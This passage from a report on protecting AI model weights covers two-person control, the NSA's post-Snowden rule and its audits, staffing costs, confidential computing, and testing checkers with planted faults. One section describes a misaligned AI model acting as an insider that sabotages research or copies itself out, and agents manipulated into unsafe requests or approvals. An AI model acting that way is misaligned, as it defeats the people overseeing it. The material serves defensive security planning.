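Schrock warns that a malicious operator could use the system that collects approvals to show each approver a different description of the same action. The suggested remedy for important requests is to show each approver what the earlier ones decided. This makes deception harder, but it also influences later approvers. A company could keep most of the protection against deception and most of the approvers' independence by hiding earlier decisions until each approver has recorded their own view, then showing all the decisions before the command runs.

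Coercion can defeat the two-person rule even when both people are loyal, as it did when criminals took the families of two Northern Bank officials hostage. But the gang had to threaten two households at once, which takes more people and planning than threatening one. Coercion would be harder still if the approver were in another city and the technicians didn't know the approver's name in advance.

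Finally, a thief may not need to go anywhere near the rule, if one administrator can reach a backup or a checkpoint alone.

### The NSA's rule after Snowden

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, made the best-documented attempt to impose a two-person rule on computer administrators. Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from the agency's systems. He was a system administrator, and people in that job can reach much of what is on a network because they keep it running.

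The agency's director, General Keith Alexander, told the House Select Intelligence Committee on 18 June 2013 that the agency was working on a two-person rule for administrators and on ways to stop people from taking data out. He said it had about a thousand administrators, most of them contractors, but was still counting.

A month later, at the Aspen Security Forum, Alexander announced that the NSA had developed the two-person rule, according to Democracy Now!'s *NSA Chief* (2013). In *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted a fuller press account, according to which an administrator could now access or move key information only with another administrator present. The agency had also locked its server rooms and required a team of two to enter them. Alexander cautioned that fixing the agency's some 15,000 sites would take time.

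The two-person rule was one of 40 security measures the NSA began after the leak. In June 2015, the agency told Congress that it had completed 34 of them. The Department of Defense Inspector General then audited seven of the measures that mattered most for insider threats. It reported the results in August 2016, and a heavily redacted version of the report is now public. The auditors judged that the NSA had effectively implemented two of the seven measures, partly implemented two and failed to implement three effectively. Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms was one of the two partly implemented measures.

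At the four sites the auditors visited, the NSA followed consistent procedures to decide who could enter the rooms, but the auditors concluded that it didn't sufficiently oversee people and equipment inside them. At three of the sites (in Texas, Utah and North Carolina), they saw unlocked server racks. The auditors didn't choose the four sites by random sampling, so their findings can't show how common these problems were across the agency.

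The NSA also struggled to reduce the number of people the rule had to cover. Before the leak, it didn't know how many users had privileged access, meaning more access than ordinary work requires. It had kept the count in a manual spreadsheet, which it no longer had when the auditors asked. After the leak, it withdrew privileges from some users, made them apply again, and treated the resulting count as a reduction. The auditors found that the number rose steadily from then on. The same happened with staff allowed to move data on removable media.

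The NSA's managers told the auditors that they had been more concerned with acting than with assessing specific risks and planning for them. They later asked the auditors to describe this as a tactical response to an urgent situation. The auditors accepted the description but still said the agency should have had a plan and a way to measure completion. Without these, the agency had reported some measures as complete that it had only partly carried out.

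The problem with the server rooms lasted for years. Nextgov's *NSA Hasn't Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (July 2018) reported that the agency had not properly implemented two-person controls for data centres and equipment rooms, citing the first unclassified summary from the NSA's own inspector general. Defense One (2019) reported the same finding a year later. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022) still listed it among the significant outstanding findings for the six months to March 2022, nearly nine years after Alexander's announcement. The public summaries don't give the number of sites affected, so the remaining gap could have been anything from a few remote offices to a large part of the agency.

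There is no public evidence that the rule stopped or deterred a leak. A theft that someone decides not to attempt leaves no trace, and the NSA introduced so many measures at once that nobody could attribute a fall in leaks to this one. The rule, as Alexander announced it, also didn't cover every route. In 2017 Reality Winner, a translator working for an NSA contractor, printed a classified report and mailed it to a news organisation. She wasn't an administrator and didn't need to enter a server room.

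The NSA's experience is therefore better evidence about how these controls are implemented than about whether they work. An AI company has far fewer sites, but it could make the same mistakes if it doesn't know who has privileged access or if it reports the rule as complete once the door has two badge readers.

### Rotation, reporting lines and vetting

Companies can make collusion harder by rotating who works with whom. Rotation stops partners from becoming so trusting that they no longer watch each other, and it limits how long two colluders can rely on working together. However, new partners may know less about each other's equipment and so be easier to deceive.

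With random assignment, nobody can choose their partner. Thirteen custodians can form 78 pairs, so if two of them are colluding, the chance that a random draw pairs them for a particular job is 1 in 78.

Random assignment protects a single job well, but it does much less for a post that is staffed all the time. A week has 21 eight-hour shifts, so if the company drew a new pair for each shift, the two colluders could wait to be paired, which would happen about once every four weeks on average. Random assignment is more useful for rare acts, such as moving a copy of the weights to another building, especially if the company announces the names only shortly beforehand. The company should also refuse last-minute swaps, which would let the colluders arrange their own pairing.

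Choosing an approver from a separate reporting line protects against pressure more than conspiracy. An approver who works for the requester's manager may approve a doubtful command because the project is late. An approver from the security team has less reason to do so, but may understand the command less well. For the few most dangerous commands, adding a third person can help, with one approver chosen for expertise and another for independence. Schrock's design supports independent approval by making a refusal final and signed, so the dissent is on record. The company would still have to show that refusal to anyone who receives a similar request later, or a thief could ask again.

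**Vetting** reduces the chance that either person is dishonest. It did not stop Snowden, who held a top-secret clearance while working at the NSA. Vetting also goes out of date quickly, because a custodian who was loyal and solvent when hired may be neither two years later. None of the sources on the NSA or on AI security tests how much any of these four countermeasures reduces theft, so a company has to rely on reasoning to choose among them.

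### The cost of a continuously staffed post

A week has 168 hours, so a post with two people present at all times needs 336 person-hours a week. If each person works 35 hours a week, the post needs 9.6 people, or 10 in practice.

This leaves out time away from the post. If each person spends ten weeks a year on leave, public holidays, sickness and training, they work an average of about 28 hours a week at the post, and the company needs 12 people. If each of the three daily shifts also overlaps with the next by half an hour for a handover, the weekly total rises to 357 person-hours, and the company needs 13 people.

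On the same assumptions, a one-person post would need seven people, so the two-person rule adds six. If each costs the company $200,000 a year (an assumed figure), the rule costs about $1.2 million a year per post, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Finding six more people who are skilled, vetted and willing to work nights may be harder than paying them, and each is another person a foreign agency could recruit.

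Most rooms don't need a permanent pair. If technicians carry out 500 two-hour repairs a year, the second person has to be present for 1,000 hours, about two-thirds of one employee's working year. The company can lock the room the rest of the time. This saves most of the cost of a permanent pair, but the company has to keep someone on call because servers also fail at night.

### Delay in emergencies and in research

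If a server fails at three in the morning and the on-call second custodian lives 40 minutes away, the repair starts at least 40 minutes late. The delay matters little if the company can move the work to other machines, but a fault that spreads, such as a coolant leak above a row of racks, could destroy a lot of equipment in that time. The exception that lets one person shut down a server can also cover closing a valve or cutting the power. Spare servers help too, because a repair that can wait until morning needs no emergency exception.

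The NSA gave a similar reason for its slow progress. In its response to the 2016 audit, it argued that its needs shifted daily with world events and that it had to balance them against security. This describes the problem fairly, but an organisation can use the same argument to justify almost any delay in adopting a rule.

In research, the delays are shorter but more frequent. Suppose 200 researchers each make two requests a day that need a colleague's approval, and wait 15 minutes for each. Together they wait 100 hours a day. They can do other work while they wait, so they lose less time than that, but returning to the interrupted task takes time too. If an approver spends three minutes on each request, approvals take another 20 hours a day, nearly three people's full-time work.

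At this rate, approvers would probably stop reading the requests carefully. Schrock advises companies to reserve multi-person approval for rare actions with serious consequences, and warns that extra approvers can make matters worse if each feels less responsible. The better way to protect research speed is to reduce the number of requests. For example, in the SL5 draft's design, AI models run research experiments in confined environments outside the Weight Enclaves, which are the most tightly controlled systems.

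The requirement that each Weight Enclave fit inside one building can also cause delays. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that it may make training one model across several sites infeasible. They speculate that someone could carry the updates between sites on a drive once a day. If two people made a four-hour round trip every day, that would take 56 person-hours a week, and the training run would have to wait for each delivery.

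### The case for removing human access

All these costs come from letting people near the weights and then watching them. A company could instead design its machines so that no employee can read the weights. Any number of colluding custodians would then be no more dangerous than one.

The main technology for this is confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted everywhere except inside a protected area. The weights arrive at the server encrypted. The chip uses a secret built in by the manufacturer to prove its identity and show which program it is running. A separate system releases the decryption key only if both are as expected. The chip then decrypts the weights inside the protected area and encrypts anything sensitive again before it leaves, so an administrator with full control of the server sees only encrypted data.

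A locked-down machine adds to this by running only programs the company has signed, and by destroying its keys if someone opens the case. A hardware limit on outgoing data, like the one in the SL5 draft, gives some protection even if every other control fails, because it doesn't depend on anyone's loyalty or attention. Research on double checks suggests that a second technician will become less reliable late at night and after hundreds of shifts.

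Security specialists take the idea seriously. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among priorities for AI security and a tamper-resistant hardware module for holding weights eighth. Several of the paper's writers disclosed that they work for companies that could profit from some of its recommendations, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. The NSA considered a simpler version of the idea in 2013, when Alexander wanted to know whether technology could take over more of the administrators' work, according to Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions*.

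Someone still has to install, repair and update the machines. A technician handles the chip before it holds any weights and again when it breaks. An engineer writes the programs the chip will run, and someone signs them. Whoever controls the signing key could approve a program that sends the weights out, so the key replaces the server as the insider's best target.

Thiergart and colleagues point out that current systems also don't stop someone from combining individually permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, addresses this by having the chip verify the sequence of tasks and by not trusting the server's main processor. An AI company could also allow only larger, pre-verified programs that can't leak data alone or together, though this may make its software more complicated. New chip features take years to develop, and Thiergart and colleagues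 warn that AI companies can influence manufacturers' designs only early in the process.

A second person at the rack is most useful against physical attacks, which commercial chips aren't designed to resist, so two-person control and the chips' built-in security cover different weaknesses.

Removing access is probably the better long-term aim, but a few actions would still need two people. A company might sign a new program a few times a week, change the limit on outgoing data once a year, and open a machine only after erasing its keys. Two-person approval suits these actions because they are rare enough for people to take each one seriously and, except for urgent repairs, can wait until a qualified colleague has read the details.

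### AI agents as requesters and approvers

AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands themselves, now do some of the work that used to need an administrator. If an agent requests the key to a server, somebody has to decide whether it counts as one of the two people required for access.

Under Schrock's draft, an AI agent can start a request but only humans can approve it, so a faulty or manipulated agent can't act alone. The ban on approving one's own request is harder to apply if an engineer has told the agent what to do. A system that records the agent as the initiator might let that engineer approve the request, and one person would then have made both decisions. The company should treat whoever instructed the agent as the requester.

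The SL5 draft has no category for an AI agent that holds access. Thiergart and colleagues do describe a misaligned AI model, one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend, as a form of insider threat that might sabotage research or copy itself out. They expect defences against foreign states to cover much of this risk, and leave specific measures for later versions. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance, ahead of confidential computing. One of that paper's writers co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents.

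Using an AI system as the approver is more tempting because it can read a whole script in seconds at any hour and may recognise a harmful line that a tired colleague would miss.

A model used as the second approver can't do everything a person does. It has no career to lose and can't testify, and an administrator who controls the computer it runs on may be able to change its answer. If the agent making the request and the system approving it are copies of the same model, they are likely to miss the same problems, and a misleading instruction that works on one may work on the other. The SL5 draft's vetting of custodians also relies on interviews and background checks, which have no equivalent for a model.

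A company can still benefit from an AI reviewer that can block requests or explain them to the human approvers, as long as it never supplies one of the two approvals. If the reviewer makes a mistake, the company loses some time, but two people must still agree before anyone can access the weights. However, the approvers may come to rely on the reviewer, as students did when they inspected circuit boards that a robot had already checked.

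## How can an organisation test whether the second person is checking?

A colleague who approves every request may be reading each one carefully or not at all. The approvals look the same either way, so an organisation has to test the checking itself to find out which.

### Why a clean record proves little

Suppose technicians carry out 500 repairs in a year and nobody reports a mistake. Either they made none, or they made some that nobody noticed. If they make a mistake in 1% of repairs, the chance of a year without any is about 0.7%, so some mistakes almost certainly went unnoticed. But the company can't be sure the rate is 1%, because it would have to learn the rate from the same reports.

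A checker's record of finding no errors is just as hard to interpret, because the first technician may be excellent or the checker may be signing without looking. Watson and Sides list failure to investigate errors made during checks as a common reason that checks work badly, but a company can investigate only the errors it discovers.

### Planting harmless faults

A company can test whether the second person is checking by planting harmless faults and counting how many that person finds. Security engineers test sensors in a similar way, rather than judging them by how rarely they raise an alarm. In the course material for an *Integrated Performance Testing Workshop*, testers walk, crawl or run past a sensor to find out whether it detects them.

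For example, a test team could take a server that holds no weights, label it with a number one digit different from the one on the work order, and put it in a rack. It could also ask an approver to release a key to the wrong server, after setting the system to block the release even if the approver agrees. Someone on the test team has to track every planted fault, step in before it causes harm, and remove it if nobody finds it.

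The test also has to reach the second person, because the company learns nothing about them if the first technician spots the wrong label. The team can plant the fault after the first check, or ask the first technician to confidently read out the wrong number. The second method more closely reproduces assumed verification, but it requires one colleague to deceive another.

### Threat image projection at airports

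Airports have tested baggage screeners with planted faults for more than 25 years. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US aviation regulator was introducing software that randomly showed screeners fictional weapons and recorded their responses. This method, called threat image projection, inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the inserted image. Otherwise, staff search the bag.

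One reason for doing this is that people often miss things they rarely see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more willing to answer that nothing was there, but they didn't become consistently worse at telling targets from other objects. Small studies may have exaggerated this shift.

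Planted targets can partly reverse people's tendency to miss rare targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search screens for rare letters. In one experiment, adding planted targets raised the share of unplanted targets that students found from 68% to 76%. In another, students looked for two letters, but some groups had only one of them planted. Those groups got better at finding that letter but not the other. A company that plants only wrong serial numbers may therefore train its technicians to check serial numbers without making them more likely to notice an unexpected cable.

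Other results for planted targets are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed targets, including having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases didn't improve detection over having two people screen. The case for planted faults is therefore stronger for measuring checks than for improving them.

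*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the screeners' scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored well on projected threats also did better in the covert tests. But the screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower share than for the projected ones, so the scores overstated their real performance.

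Baggage screeners may recognise some of the projected threat images as tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images. The screeners judged 34% to contain visible flaws or unrealistic scenarios, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A new label on an old server could similarly give away a planted fault, and technicians might learn to look for new labels instead of wrong numbers.

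Planted threats can also show when attention fails. A newsletter from CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more projected threats after ten minutes. An escort may have to watch a technician for much longer than that.

### How many faults a company needs to plant

Suppose a company wants to show that its checkers catch at least 95% of faults. If their true rate were exactly 95%, the chance that they would catch 59 in a row is 0.95 to the power 59, or about 0.048. This is just under 5%, so a company whose checkers catch all 59 can claim a detection rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. Other claims need different numbers:

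| Detection rate the company wants to support | Faults needed with no misses | Faults needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The test is strict, since checkers who catch 98% of faults on average would catch all 59 only about 30% of the time. The company should decide how many faults to plant and how many misses to allow before it starts, because otherwise it could keep planting faults until the result looked good.

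At 500 repairs a year, planting 59 faults in one year would affect nearly 12% of jobs. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied aimed to project threats onto 2.9% of bags. At that rate, the company would need about four years to plant all 59. It could plant faults more often, but technicians would come to expect them and check more carefully than usual. Planting a few faults all the time largely avoids this problem because technicians are then tested under their normal working conditions.

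Judging individuals takes far more faults. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 projected threats per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which means that real differences between screeners accounted for about 70% of the variation in their scores and chance for the rest. They recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person, which took 214 threats on average. They also confirmed a standard formula for how reliability changes with the length of a test. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

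kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With ten faults per technician instead of 100, k is 0.1 and the reliability falls from 0.7 to about 0.19. More than 80% of the variation in technicians' scores would be due to luck, so a company shouldn't reward or discipline anyone based on ten faults.

These calculations don't apply to theft, and they assume that the faults resemble real mistakes and that catching one doesn't affect the chance of catching the next.

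### Who should run the tests

*Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Congress's audit agency (GAO), gives a reason to have outsiders run the tests. Local staff of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had been running covert tests at their own airports. In 2015 a contractor ran the same kind of test at 40 of those airports, and TSA officials said the screeners did worse than in the local tests.

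The officials suspected that the local tests hadn't stayed secret. At seven of the ten airports GAO contacted, staff had trouble finding role players the screeners wouldn't recognise. One small airport resorted to new hires, members of the National Guard and FBI employees. A data centre has fewer staff than most airports, so its technicians would recognise a colleague even more easily.

A company also has to make sure the tests take place. In 2013 nearly 14% of US airports submitted no results from projected threats. TSA blamed this partly on new X-ray machines that weren't compatible with the software, and it had no process for checking which airports had reported. GAO now lists its recommendation to collect complete results (GAO, 2016) as implemented.

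### Auditing the records

A company can plant faults in only a few jobs, but it can search the records of all of them for entries that don't make sense. For example, fitting a new drive takes minutes, so if the entries for sealing the old drive and fitting the new one are eight seconds apart, somebody made at least one at the wrong time. The pair may have done the work properly and filled in the form afterwards, so the auditor should ask them before suspecting a false entry. This test catches only careless people, since anyone can wait a few minutes before ticking the next box.

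Door logs provide a second source of evidence. A custodian can't have confirmed a step at the rack at 14:05 if the door system recorded them leaving at 13:50. The clocks on the door system and the system that records confirmations have to agree, though, and a door log misses anyone who followed a colleague through an open door.

Too much agreement is also suspicious. Suppose two custodians separately type each drive's serial number, and each mistypes one number in 200. A thousand repairs should then produce about ten mismatches. If there are none, one custodian is probably copying from the other. For software approvals, the auditor can compare the length of the script with the time between opening and approving it, since someone who approves a 200-line script after four seconds hasn't read it.

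These comparisons can't show whether the second person looked at the label, but video often can. If one check in ten isn't genuine, an auditor who watches 29 randomly chosen checks has a 95% chance of seeing at least one that isn't. Where a company bans cameras, an observer has to attend in person, and people tend to check more carefully when someone is watching.

The auditor should come from outside the team, because a team would find it hard to judge whether its own checks are independent. A U.S. Department of Energy handbook (2014) has assessors examine whether independent verifications are "truly performed independently".

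### Unannounced escort drills

In an escort drill, a role player poses as a visitor and breaks a rule to see whether the escort reacts. The U.S. Department of Energy's *EA-20 Appraisal Guide* (2026), which covers security inspections, lists limited-notice and limited-scope performance tests, both of which suit this purpose. Under an older department definition, a limited-scope test evaluates specific skills, equipment or procedures, and the evaluators may interrupt or redirect events.

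In a server room, the role player might arrive as a manufacturer's technician and ask the escort to fetch a screwdriver. An escort who leaves has failed the drill. If the escort stays, the role player could take out an undeclared phone or plug a harmless device into a machine that holds no weights. The guards' supervisor needs to know about the drill so that nobody uses force, and the role player should stop as soon as anyone objects.

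The test team has to decide beforehand what counts as a pass. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Escort Procedures for Visitors* (2024), written for its headquarters, has some rules that are easy to test. It recommends that escorts stay with visitors from the entry turnstile to the exit turnstile, and limits each escort to five visitors, or three in security areas. But an escort could follow these rules while looking at a phone, so the drill also needs to test attention, for example with the hidden device.

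Drills take a lot of work, so a company will have few results. If escorts pass all 12 drills in a year, the company can be 95% confident only that they would pass at least 78% of such drills.

### Effects on trust and privacy

Staff may resent tests that deceive them. A company can reduce this resentment by telling them that it plants faults, but not when, much as airport screeners know that software monitors them. It should also prefer outsiders to accomplices from the same team, because a technician whose partner has tricked them may become more watchful but may also stop asking that partner for help.

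Tests can also make people anxious. Screeners told TSA that parts of their annual certification test caused unnecessary anxiety and affected their performance. TSA then allowed practice runs and spread the test over the year, and pass rates rose. They may have risen because screeners were calmer or because the test had become easier.

More dangerously, someone may mistake a real theft for a drill. Buser and colleagues warn of a related problem at airports, where a screener who learns that no fictional threat is present may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Staff should treat every fault as real until the test team confirms otherwise.

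Record audits affect privacy more than planted faults do, because video and door logs also show when people take breaks and whom they talk to. If managers use them to check punctuality, staff will see the security programme as surveillance and have less reason to cooperate with it. The company can restrict the footage to a separate audit team and delete it after a fixed period. A shorter period protects privacy better, but the company may discover a theft only after deleting the evidence.

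### A trial of per-step confirmation

Researchers could also use planted faults to run the missing experiment on per-step records. They would randomly assign pairs of technicians either to confirm each step or to sign once at the end. Both groups should do the same repairs from the same written instructions, since otherwise an advantage for the per-step group might come from clearer instructions. The main outcome would be the share of planted faults still undetected when the pair signs off the job.

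The number of faults depends on the difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose pairs who sign at the end miss 20% of faults, and per-step confirmation would reduce this to 10%. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size), each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196 faults,

or roughly 200. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Smaller effects need far more faults. Detecting a fall from 20% to 15% would take about 900 in each group.

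The formula treats faults as independent, but a careless pair will tend to miss several. If each pair encounters m faults, researchers multiply the required number of faults by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how similar each pair's results are across faults. With ten faults per pair and ρ at 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so each group needs about 380 faults, or 38 pairs. Using more pairs with fewer faults each would reduce the total number of faults needed.

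Researchers should also record false alarms and the time each job takes, because these may outweigh the benefit of a form that catches more faults. If observers or cameras record whether the second person looked at each faulty item, researchers can distinguish faults the person never looked at from faults they looked at but missed. Per-step records might reduce the first kind of miss without affecting the second.

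A single company probably couldn't run the trial on real repairs. Even with only 200 faults in each group, planting them in 5% of jobs would take 8,000 jobs, or 16 years at 500 repairs a year. Simulated repairs with faults in 20% of jobs would reduce this to 2,000 jobs, which would take two-person teams about 1,300 person-hours at 20 minutes each. Participants would expect more faults than they do at work, so both groups would probably miss fewer than usual. The trial would therefore be more reliable for comparing the two records than for estimating how many faults either group would catch in a real data centre.
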